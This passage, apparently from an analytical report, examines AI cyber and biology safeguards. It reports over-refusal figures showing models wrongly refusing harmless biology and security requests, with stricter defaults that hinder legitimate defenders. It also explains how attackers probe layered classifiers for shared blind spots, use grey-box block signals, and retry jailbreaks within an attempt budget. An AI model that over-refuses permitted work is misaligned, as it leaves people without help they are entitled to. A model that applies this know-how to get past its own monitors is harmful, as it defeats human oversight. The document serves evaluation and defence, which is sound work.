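The second and third figures are likely to be worse than each layer's ordinary score, because earlier layers have already stopped the easy attacks. Attackers make the problem worse when they try, say, fifty wordings and keep the one that beats every layer. They are then searching for weaknesses the layers share, which a calculation that treats the layers as independent leaves out.

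Miss rates combine differently in OpenAI's two-tier monitor. The reasoner receives only what the topical classifiers pass on, so an attack succeeds if it beats either tier. If each tier missed 10% of the attacks it received, the pair would miss 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). This arrangement uses less computing than running the reasoner on every message, but it provides less protection. OpenAI limits the loss by letting any one of several topical classifiers send a message on to the reasoner.

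OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". The idea is that if both learned from the same examples, neither would have learned to catch a kind of attack missing from those examples. Separate training should make shared gaps less common, but it can't rule them out, because the same company wrote both policies and may have overlooked the same attack in each. OpenAI makes no similar statement in its account of cyber training.

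To show that the layers fail independently, OpenAI would have to run the same attacks through every layer without letting any layer block them, record each layer's verdict, and count how often the failures coincide. If the reasoner misses 10% of all attacks and also 10% of those that got past the refusal, the two layers' failures are independent on that set. If it instead misses 60% of those that got past the refusal, the two layers tend to miss the same attacks, and the second adds much less protection than its 10% overall miss rate suggests. The test needs many attacks, since even zero joint failures in 3,000 attacks would be compatible with a true joint failure rate of about 0.1%. The attackers would also have to try to beat the whole stack, because attacks designed for one layer could make the layers look more independent than they are.

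The closest thing to such a measurement comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared three detectors on attacks by human red-teamers, drawn from a collection of about 7,000 exchanges. Two detectors were separate language models trained as classifiers, one larger than the other, and the third was a probe, a very simple classifier of a model's activations. The probe's scores agreed less with the larger language model's scores than the smaller language model's did, and combining the probe with the larger model stopped more attacks than combining the two language models.

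All three detectors were trained on the same kind of data, so the useful difference between them seems to have come from what each one examined, which was internal activity in one case and text in the others. This suggests that OpenAI's mix of activation and text classifiers may do as much as their separate training to keep them from missing the same attacks. However, the researchers measured how similarly the detectors ranked attacks, not how often they failed together, and they used a fixed set of attacks that nobody was adapting to evade the detectors.

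Even fully independent layers give limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each try had a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent tries would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation should therefore include account-level enforcement, which acts late but can cut a thousand tries down to twenty.

### What defenders give up

The contractor is one of the people these protections hinder. Besides the jump from 2.4% to 92% on proof-of-concept exploits, OpenAI reports that Daybreak Blue raises Astra's completion of cyber red-teaming tasks, in which a tester plays the attacker with permission, from 7.4% to 76.9%, and its completion of tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws to 100%. The difference between Astra's results with and without Daybreak Blue is a fair measure of what an honest security worker loses by not having approval.

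The safeguards had already become stricter with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, though that count would also rise if the safeguards blocked more harmless requests. OpenAI acknowledged that the blocks could inconvenience users, and it let users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, easily retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

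Biology offers a cleaner measurement of over-refusal, because OpenAI and an outside organisation both tested it. On OpenAI's own set of harmless biology requests, Astra wrongly refused 2.2%, up from 1.1% for Sol. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model with its safeguards on and found a larger change, as OpenAI reports:

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
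| Refused requests that it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra stopped about half of the harmful requests that Sol had let through, but it wrongly refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as Sol did. OpenAI calls the change in its own test a slight regression, which is fair for an increase of about one percentage point. By SecureBio's figures, a biologist who sends a hundred such harmless requests a week would have about five refused instead of one. Blocking more harmful requests may justify these extra refusals.

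### Anthropic's classifier experiments

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the drawbacks of this kind of safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not discuss. For instance, a model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of example conversations, some allowed and some prohibited, and the researchers used them to train two classifiers. One checked what the user typed, and the other scored the answer after every token and could stop it midway.

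The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win, a tester had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of testing, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

One tester did appear to succeed. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. Scoring classifiers in isolation would not reveal this failure in the surrounding system, and neither would multiplying miss rates.

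The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be a practical product, so the researchers built a more usable version. In automated tests, this version refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38 percentage points of real traffic and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The paper's best-known results therefore come from two different systems, because people spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, while the later version was tested mainly with automated attacks.

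A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported that some attacks could evade this design because they looked harmless to a classifier that read only the question or only the answer. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Evading the old classifiers also reduced the model's ability. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between those two results suggests that a better attack could keep more of the model's ability.

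Reading everything together took 50% more computing. To reduce this, the researchers first put a small classifier in front of a larger one, then replaced the small one with a probe. A probe adds little computing because it uses numbers the main model has already computed. By the paper's estimate for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

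A probe trained in the ordinary way to judge unfinished answers can give harmless text too high a harm score. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph on laboratory safety and one then turns into instructions for a weapon, training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. They also average its score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't cut an answer off.

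In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so the decision does not depend on the classifier alone.

Testers attacked each version with a new set of eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

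| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the vulnerability counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none would turn up by luck about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the payment rules between some rounds, and the systems protected different Claude models.

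The refusal rates need similar care. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. A rate for all traffic also obscures how often the minority of users who ask about toxins are refused. If biology research made up 1% of traffic and every refusal were a mistaken refusal of a biology research request, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that one in twenty of those requests was refused.

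Testers in the paid programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with a small classifier in front, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paid testers had found none for that version that matched an unprotected model's detail on every question, so their failure to break the final system is weaker evidence of its security than the number of hours suggests.

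### One model under two names

Both papers tested classifiers for weapons of mass destruction, where a student's question is often easier to tell from a weapon-maker's than it is in cyber. Anthropic has since adapted the design for cyber. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released two days before Astra, describes two products with identical weights. Fable is for everyone and has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which is for vetted users. As in the 2026 paper, a probe screens all of Fable's traffic and sends anything that looks like cybersecurity to a larger classifier. The probe and the classifier together determine whether to block it.

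On most of its products, Anthropic passes a blocked request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The contractor would still get an answer, though perhaps not the exploit he wanted. Because the classifiers fired on all of its cyber capability tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable offers an attacker no more cyber help than Opus 4.8 does. That holds for requests the classifiers recognise, but if an attacker disguises a request well enough, Fable itself answers it. With its safeguards off, Fable built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known Firefox flaws, in a test version without the browser's sandbox.

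At launch, Anthropic's verification programme did not yet offer the looser cyber safeguards, so the company directed security workers to another model, Claude Opus 5. It did offer the stronger model's abilities to all its enterprise customers through Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Anthropic can also serve defenders by restricting what a product can do, which doesn't require it to judge every customer's intentions. Claude Security would be little use to the contractor, who doesn't have the appointment software's source code.

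For Fable 5, the previous version, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large share |
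| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests in the low-risk category to create what it calls a safety margin. A request must look clearly safe to get through, so that fewer dangerous ones slip past by looking nearly safe. This also blocks some benign requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users.

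Fable 5.1's classifiers keep a wide safety margin because the model is better at hacking, but they allow all users to look for flaws in source code. They still block searches for flaws in compiled programs without source code, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. In Anthropic's tests on real traffic, they blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than Opus 5's.

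Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through its API, and 0.34% in its chat product. Those tests ran without the real-time classifiers, so they measure only refusals by the model itself. Security workers' requests also go through the classifiers, so their legitimate requests will probably be blocked more often than in those tests.

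## Automated attacks on the safeguards before release

OpenAI announced in August that it had "scaled up robustness testing", which could mean several things. Suppose a program plays the thief who wants Astra to write an exploit for the clinic's appointment software. The program could try a thousand wordings instead of ten, or use more computing power to work longer on each one. OpenAI could add other attacking programs, since a single program may settle on a few tricks. It could let each attack run for forty messages instead of one. It could also show the attacker things the thief would never see, such as Astra's private reasoning and the written policy that the safeguards enforce.

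Running more attacks is a poor substitute for varying them. A thousand attempts by a program that uses only one technique may find fewer weaknesses than fifty attempts by five different programs. Long conversations also use more computing, so the same budget allows fewer of them.

OpenAI's tests of Astra involved all of these in some form. Some targeted the model alone, without classifiers or monitors, while others targeted the model and its safeguards together. A score for the model alone, whether good or bad, doesn't prove whether the whole system would withstand an attack.

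### GPT-Red

One of the attackers is GPT-Red, a model used to find inputs that make OpenAI's other models break their rules. OpenAI uses it for adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model during training so that it learns to resist. OpenAI wants this training to make models more resistant without making them worse at legitimate tasks.

OpenAI also tests its models with attacks that GPT-Red wrote. A model trained and tested against the same attacker might pass by recognising that attacker's habits, so OpenAI keeps some attackers out of training. A model that resists a held-out attacker has at least learned something more general than how to resist GPT-Red. The precaution is imperfect because attackers from one company can share blind spots, just as its safeguards can.

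### A fixed set of hostile prompts

For its static test, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity and ran them on the model without its other safeguards. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts, with instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from a held-out attacker. The score is the share of prompts that got no unsafe help. OpenAI gives these results for cyber, including two smaller models that it released on 22 September and treats as High rather than Critical:

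| Model | Cyber jailbreaks refused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |

The widths of the intervals imply a set of roughly 350 to 400 prompts, and Astra gave unsafe help on about thirty of them. The intervals for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are too far apart for chance in the choice of prompts to explain the difference. But the intervals account only for chance, and would be just as narrow if the prompts were a poor sample of the attacks that Astra will face. There is good reason to think these prompts favour the newer model.

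Suppose that an old model and a new one are equally robust. Each fails against 10% of all the attacks that a program can invent, but their weaknesses are unrelated. If a tester collects only attacks that succeed against the old model, the old model will resist none of them. The new model will resist about 90%, because only about a tenth of them also work against it. The new model will look much more robust, although neither model is harder to jailbreak than the other.

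OpenAI acknowledges this effect, saying that the older models' low scores are expected on prompts designed to beat them and don't represent performance on real traffic. The effect seems to have been weaker in cyber than in biology, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cyber prompts but only 5.8% of those in one of the two biology sets, where Astra refused 97.3%. Some of Astra's 32.5-point improvement on the cyber set is probably real, but this test can't measure how much.

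Comparing Astra with the other GPT-6 models is fairer. The prompts were aimed at past models, so they give Astra no obvious advantage over GPT-6 Sol, yet Astra's refusal rate was about 12 points higher. GPT-6 Luna also scored higher than Sol, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Astra may also have trained on attacks much like the ones in the test, a problem the held-out attacker is meant to address. But OpenAI reports one combined score, 91.5%, for the familiar and held-out halves of the set. If Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, it scored only 83% on the held-out half. If it did equally well on both, training on familiar attacks gave it no special advantage. Separate scores would show which is closer to the truth, and OpenAI could easily publish them without helping an attacker.

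Astra also refused a smaller share of prompts in cyber than in the other subjects. It refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts in each of the four biology and violence sets. The cyber prompts may be harder, but the lower score is still concerning because cyber is the only field in which OpenAI rates Astra Critical.

The attacks that worked on Astra came from a program that had developed them against an older model. An attacker who wrote prompts for Astra and revised them based on its responses would probably succeed more often.

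### Conversations and attacker budgets

OpenAI's multi-turn test comes closer to that situation. The attacking programs converse with the model and change strategy in response to its answers. They come from OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises, and OpenAI kept them out of Astra's training. Because each attack adapts to the model being tested, the test doesn't favour a newer model in the way a fixed set of attacks does.

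In the test, OpenAI also gives the attacker a budget of n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. This is reasonable because an attacker needs only one working exploit, even if it comes after 99 refusals.

Suppose that each attempt has the same chance, p, of getting unsafe help, and that the attempts are independent. The model has a 1 − p chance of surviving one attempt and a (1 − p) × (1 − p) chance of surviving two. Its chance of surviving n attempts is:

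(1 − p)^n

Small differences in p grow into large ones as the budget rises:

| Breach rate per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 91.5% | 41.1% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The top row uses Astra's failure rate from the static test. At that rate, the model would be more likely than not to fail within eight attempts, even though it refuses more than nine prompts in ten. Reducing the breach rate tenfold lets the model withstand about ten times as many attempts with the same chance of a breach. For example, a model with a 0.1% rate is about as likely to be breached in a thousand attempts as a model with a 1% rate is in a hundred.

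The formula also helps interpret the per-query scores that OpenAI reports. For example, OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to measure resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a web page or file to redirect an agent from its user's task. Resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a gain of less than four points that cut the failure rate about eighteenfold. If attempts were independent, the chance of withstanding a hundred of them would have risen from 2% to 81%. The chance of withstanding a thousand would still be only 12%.

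Real requests don't all have the same breach rate, and this changes the shape of the curve. Imagine ten prohibited requests. Nine never get unsafe help, however often the attacker tries, and the tenth gets it in 10% of attempts. The average breach rate is 1%, the same as if every request had a 1% rate, but the average survival rates soon separate:

| Attempts at each request | All ten requests at 1% | One request at 10%, nine at 0% |
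|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.0% |

In the right-hand column, the safeguard is almost certain to fail on the weak request within a hundred attempts. The attacker then has nothing left to break, so the curve levels off at 90%. The same happens to a lesser degree with any mixture of easy and hard requests. The average of (1 − p)^n over the requests is never lower than the formula's value at the average p, because (1 − p)^n curves upward as p changes.

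A flat curve at a high budget can therefore look more reassuring than it should. An attacker who wants the tenth request answered will almost certainly succeed, and if that request is for a working exploit, the other nine hardly matter. The curve's shape also depends on how the attacker uses the budget. If each attempt uses a request chosen at random, the average rate of 1% applies to every attempt, and the curve is steep again. OpenAI's definition, which requires the model to survive "all n attacks", fits either way of using the budget.

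The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, because an attacker that learns from its failures should be more likely to succeed on its fiftieth attempt than on its first. A curve based on the first few attempts could then overstate how well the model would resist a patient attacker. It could also understate the model's resistance if the attacker uses up its good ideas early, because later attempts would add little.

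Grading errors cause more trouble as the budget grows. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that it expected scores to vary more at high budgets because both the model and the grader have to perform correctly in every scenario. If a grader wrongly marks one in a thousand harmless conversations as harmful, a model that never gave unsafe help would still appear to survive a hundred attempts only about 90% of the time, and a thousand attempts about 37% of the time. A grader that overlooks harmful answers would make the model look safer than it is.

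In the multi-turn test, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5 Thinking. It called the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test, but they agree with the static scores of 59% and 57%. The similarity also makes sense because OpenAI had mainly strengthened the classifiers and other protections around GPT-5.6, and both tests exclude most of those.

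Astra also did better than the earlier models on the multi-turn test. OpenAI regards this as promising evidence that its robustness training generalises, since these attackers were quite different from those used in training. The multi-turn result is better evidence of improvement than the rise from 59% to 91.5%, because neither familiarity with the attacker nor prompts aimed at older models can easily explain it. It also supports the claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks extends to longer interactions.

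### Attacking the model and its safeguards together

Customers use Astra with its classifiers and monitors running, so OpenAI also attacked the whole system. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, and thinks some probably exist for any model based on deep learning, the technique behind all of today's large language models. Its stated aim is to make finding one take considerable time and effort, which is more modest than preventing them and probably more realistic.

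OpenAI began with regression testing, in which testers rerun known jailbreaks on a new model. Training a new model produces different weights, so a jailbreak that OpenAI blocked on an earlier model might work again. OpenAI found no material regressions among the historical jailbreaks it tried on Astra.

For cyber, OpenAI tested whether a jailbreak could get Astra to produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known browser-engine flaws. None of the previously reported jailbreaks did. Astra had scored 100% on the benchmark under looser safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards stopped these jailbreaks from working.

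Regression testing uses attacks the defender has already seen, so a safeguard might block the old wording but miss the same idea in new words. OpenAI therefore also tried systematic variations of established attacks, and these produced no successful exploits on the benchmark either. This is stronger evidence than the regression result, but it only covers families of attack that OpenAI already knew about.

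OpenAI's search for new kinds of jailbreak had less reassuring results. It found additional ones that got Astra to help develop exploits, and put mitigations in place. OpenAI doesn't say how many it found, how much help they provided or how long each took to find. It was still testing the mitigations against new and adapted attacks when it published the results.

These findings are hard to compare with the clean results for older jailbreaks because OpenAI describes the outcomes differently. It judged the older jailbreaks on whether they produced a qualifying exploit, but says the new ones produced "exploit-development assistance", which could mean anything from a useful hint to a nearly finished program. A jailbreak that failed to produce a qualifying exploit could still have gotten Astra to explain the hardest step, which might be enough for a skilled attacker. Under the looser standard,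 some of the older jailbreaks might therefore have counted as successes too.

OpenAI's testers had a large advantage over real attackers. In much of the work, they could read the internal policies that the safeguards enforce and Astra's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. When an attack failed, they could often see why and adjust the next one. An outsider would usually need more attempts to find the same weakness, so criminals might not have found the new jailbreaks as quickly as OpenAI did.

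The system had these weaknesses even though it had passed every regression and variation test. On 1 September, two days before the release began, OpenAI said a new wave of red-teaming with its latest attackers was still in progress. The search had probably not found every jailbreak by then.

### What 200,000 GPU-hours measures

This work is estimated at 200,000 A100-equivalent (A100e) GPU-hours. An A100 is an Nvidia chip for running AI models, and OpenAI converts time on other chips into the time an A100 would have needed. One A100 would take almost 23 years to do that much computing, and a thousand would take a little over eight days.

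The figure covers only the computing that Astra used to respond to attacks in one measured portion of the automated red-teaming. OpenAI leaves out the computing used by the attacking models and by other models that helped them. That omitted share could be large, because an attacker may do a lot of work before it sends its first message.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported dedicating over 700,000 A100e GPU-hours to finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The figure for Astra is less than a third of that, but it may cover only the target model, while the GPT-5.6 figure may cover all the models involved. In that case, the totals would match if Astra's attackers and helpers used two and a half times as much computing as Astra did, and the unmeasured parts of the work would raise Astra's total further. OpenAI may well have scaled up its testing in August, but these two figures aren't enough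 to confirm it.

More hours wouldn't necessarily mean better testing, and could even accompany worse testing. A larger model uses more computing for the same answer, so an hour of testing it may cover fewer attempts. OpenAI argues that GPT-Red and access to Astra's reasoning make its testers more effective for a given amount of computing. This is plausible, since testers who can see the model's reasoning should need fewer attempts to find a weakness. If so, testing could improve even as the number of hours falls.

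OpenAI aims to make jailbreaks hard to find, and a more useful measure of that would be the number of hours needed to find each new one. The total amount of computing reflects how much OpenAI searched, but not how much harder jailbreaks had become to find. If GPT-Red needed 500 hours per jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20,000 against Astra (both figures are invented), that would be good evidence of progress.

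### Weaker resistance in GPT-6.2

In their first tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra had, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Over five months, the models' own resistance therefore changed little with GPT-5.6, improved greatly with GPT-6 Astra and then lost part of that gain with GPT-6.2.

The reversal was badly timed, because the new models were also better at exploitation. Infobae reports that on OpenAI's test of browser flaws from the summer of 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Even GPT-6.2 Sol, the everyday model, succeeded in 50.5%. A jailbreak that works on either new model therefore gives an attacker more capability than it would have in September.

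OpenAI responded by moving the refusal boundary for high-risk requests, so that the models refuse more of them by default. This gives some extra protection, because an attacker has to make a request look more innocent before a model will help. But it may not repair the weakness in the models' jailbreak resistance, which is how reliably they refuse such requests when someone is trying to trick them.

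Defenders bear much of the burden of this repair. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter defaults limit some legitimate research into software flaws, and that both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber tasks. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI planned at launch to offer reduced cyber refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only to the smaller group with separate approval for Daybreak Red. He praised the company for reporting the regression plainly, but considered the regression only partly mitigated.

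An outside biology test shows how other safeguards can hide a weakness in the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening when the system's biology classifiers were off. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused under similar conditions. With the full production safeguards on, every version refused throughout the assessment.

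SecureBio received access on 26 October and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November, and the new version without the biology classifiers refused every request in the same test. SecureBio measured refusals rather than resistance to disguised requests, so the fault it found may not be the one that OpenAI found in its jailbreak tests. Passing the test that had exposed the fault is also weaker evidence than passing a test that OpenAI hadn't seen.

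If SecureBio had tested only the complete system, it would have found nothing wrong, because the classifiers blocked those requests. But the model by itself usually complied, so anyone who got past the classifiers would usually have gotten an answer. That is a strong reason to keep attacking the model by itself, even though ordinary customers never use it that way.

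## Outside testers and the grading of jailbreaks

Four private organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards for OpenAI, and none found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria for a serious one. Outsiders are a useful check on a developer's own testing because they don't share all of its blind spots and have less at stake in the launch.

The organisations used both human experts and automated attacks. They had tested earlier OpenAI models, so they knew the company's policies and had refined their methods over several launches. OpenAI considers this familiarity an advantage, and it probably is. But testers who return for every launch may rely on whatever worked last time, and they presumably want to be hired again.

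The four organisations worked through an interface that gave them grey-box access, meaning they saw more than a customer does but not everything. When the safeguards blocked a request, the interface showed which stage had blocked it. A tester who knows that the model agreed and a classifier then stopped the answer can concentrate on the classifier, whereas the thief who wants an exploit for the clinic's appointment software would learn only that his request had failed. The outside testers still seem to have seen less than OpenAI's own testers, who could read Astra's private reasoning.

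OpenAI asked the testers to submit a record of each attack so that its staff could reproduce the weakness and repair it quickly. It tracked findings and repairs throughout the testing period. Making repairs during the test is good for the product but makes the results harder to interpret, because the safeguards may have changed between the first week and the last.

### Which jailbreaks count

OpenAI grades a jailbreak in two steps. It first checks for coverage gain, meaning that the jailbreak unlocks help that OpenAI's policies forbid. If there is coverage gain, OpenAI then measures capability degradation, which is how much of its ability the model loses while jailbroken. Jailbreaking can make a model much worse at tasks, as it did in Anthropic's classifier experiments.

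OpenAI first screens a cyber jailbreak on a small part of ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser-engine flaws. It then uses the whole benchmark to measure how much ability the model loses and to help set a severity rating.

Imagine two jailbreaks. Without either of them, Astra refuses to work on any of the flaws. Jailbreak A makes it willing to try almost all of them, but leaves it so muddled that it rarely finishes. Jailbreak B works on fewer flaws and does little damage to the model's ability. All the figures here are invented except those in the last row, which reflect Astra's perfect score under looser safeguards:

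| Set-up | Flaws Astra works on | Flaws it fully exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak A | 38 | 2 |
| Jailbreak B | 15 | 14 |
| Daybreak Blue, no jailbreak | 41 | 41 |

Jailbreak B is more dangerous than Jailbreak A. Jailbreak A has a much larger coverage gain, but it keeps only 5% of Astra's ability on the benchmark, while Jailbreak B keeps 34%. Counting only how often the model agreed to help would rank Jailbreak A as more dangerous, so OpenAI has good reason to measure both how often the model agrees to help and how much ability it keeps.

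If a jailbreak had to keep half of Astra's ability to count as serious, neither would qualify, and only B would if the cut-off were a quarter. But jailbreak A still produced two working exploits for a browser engine, which might be all a criminal needs.

The quick screen could also miss narrow jailbreaks. If the subset contained eight flaws chosen at random, and a jailbreak worked on four of the 41, the subset would include none of those four about 40% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how large its subset is or how it chose the flaws, and a careful choice could reduce the problem.

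More broadly, ExploitBench covers only one kind of work on one piece of software. A jailbreak that got Astra to plan an intrusion into a company's network, but not to write browser exploits, could look harmless on it. Contamination could also distort the grading, because a jailbreak that impaired Astra's reasoning might still leave it able to recall an old exploit when it couldn't work out a new one. The benchmark would then overstate how much ability the jailbreak preserves.

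OpenAI reports that the four organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria, but they may have found others that didn't. It doesn't name the organisations, publish the severity cut-off or say how many hours they worked. The hours matter because finding nothing is much stronger evidence after a thousand hours of testing than after ten.

The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own automated searches, which found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. If those jailbreaks would have met the criteria, the outsiders missed serious weaknesses, unless OpenAI had fixed them before the outsiders tested. If they would have fallen short, the criteria exclude jailbreaks that OpenAI thought worth fixing. The two groups' findings would be easier to reconcile if OpenAI graded them on the same published scale.

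### A shared scale for severity

In its statement of 1 September, OpenAI said that it was working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating system. Anthropic had published a draft of such a system in July, after export controls made Claude Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the episode showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic was working on its system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

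The draft rates a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
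- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Capability gain is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking skill. A jailbreak scores higher if it helps experts as well as novices, and lower if it produces many possible exploits that only an expert could sort through, since the attacker still has to supply the expertise. If there is no capability gain, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

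Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw just before then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

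The total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic's reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, when a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or when no repair is likely soon. This rule matters because a developer has a motive to call a jailbreak minor, though a developer could still do so by setting the four scores too low.

The industry version followed in November. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It is probably the system that OpenAI had mentioned. The Forum also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each range:

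| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs very heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

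The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how far the others can raise or lower it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

OpenAI's grading of Astra used some of the same factors, but a different baseline. OpenAI compared the jailbroken model with its own policies and with the model's full ability. The Forum and Anthropic also compare it with what an attacker could get elsewhere. Jailbreak A might be trivial on their scales if a freely available model could write the same two exploits, and serious if nothing else could. OpenAI's published criteria don't include this comparison, or how easily someone else could find the jailbreak.

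Measuring a jailbreak against the alternatives makes sense, because a criminal gains little from tricking Astra into giving help that an unguarded model would provide without a jailbreak. The drawback is that each time a developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model get lower severity grades. Several developers could then each cite the others' models as a reason not to hurry with a repair.

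The discovery score also needs careful interpretation, because a low score can rise suddenly and is not a good reason to postpone a repair. Jailbreaks that OpenAI's own staff found by reading Astra's private reasoning could score 0, because outsiders lack that access. If a criminal found the same jailbreak and posted it on a forum, the score would immediately rise to 3.

The damage also depends on what the model can access. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak is far worse in an agent that holds a hospital's passwords than in a chat window. The Forum's four scores describe the jailbreak, so an organisation that uses the model has to make its own assessment of the risk from the model's access.

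### Government testers

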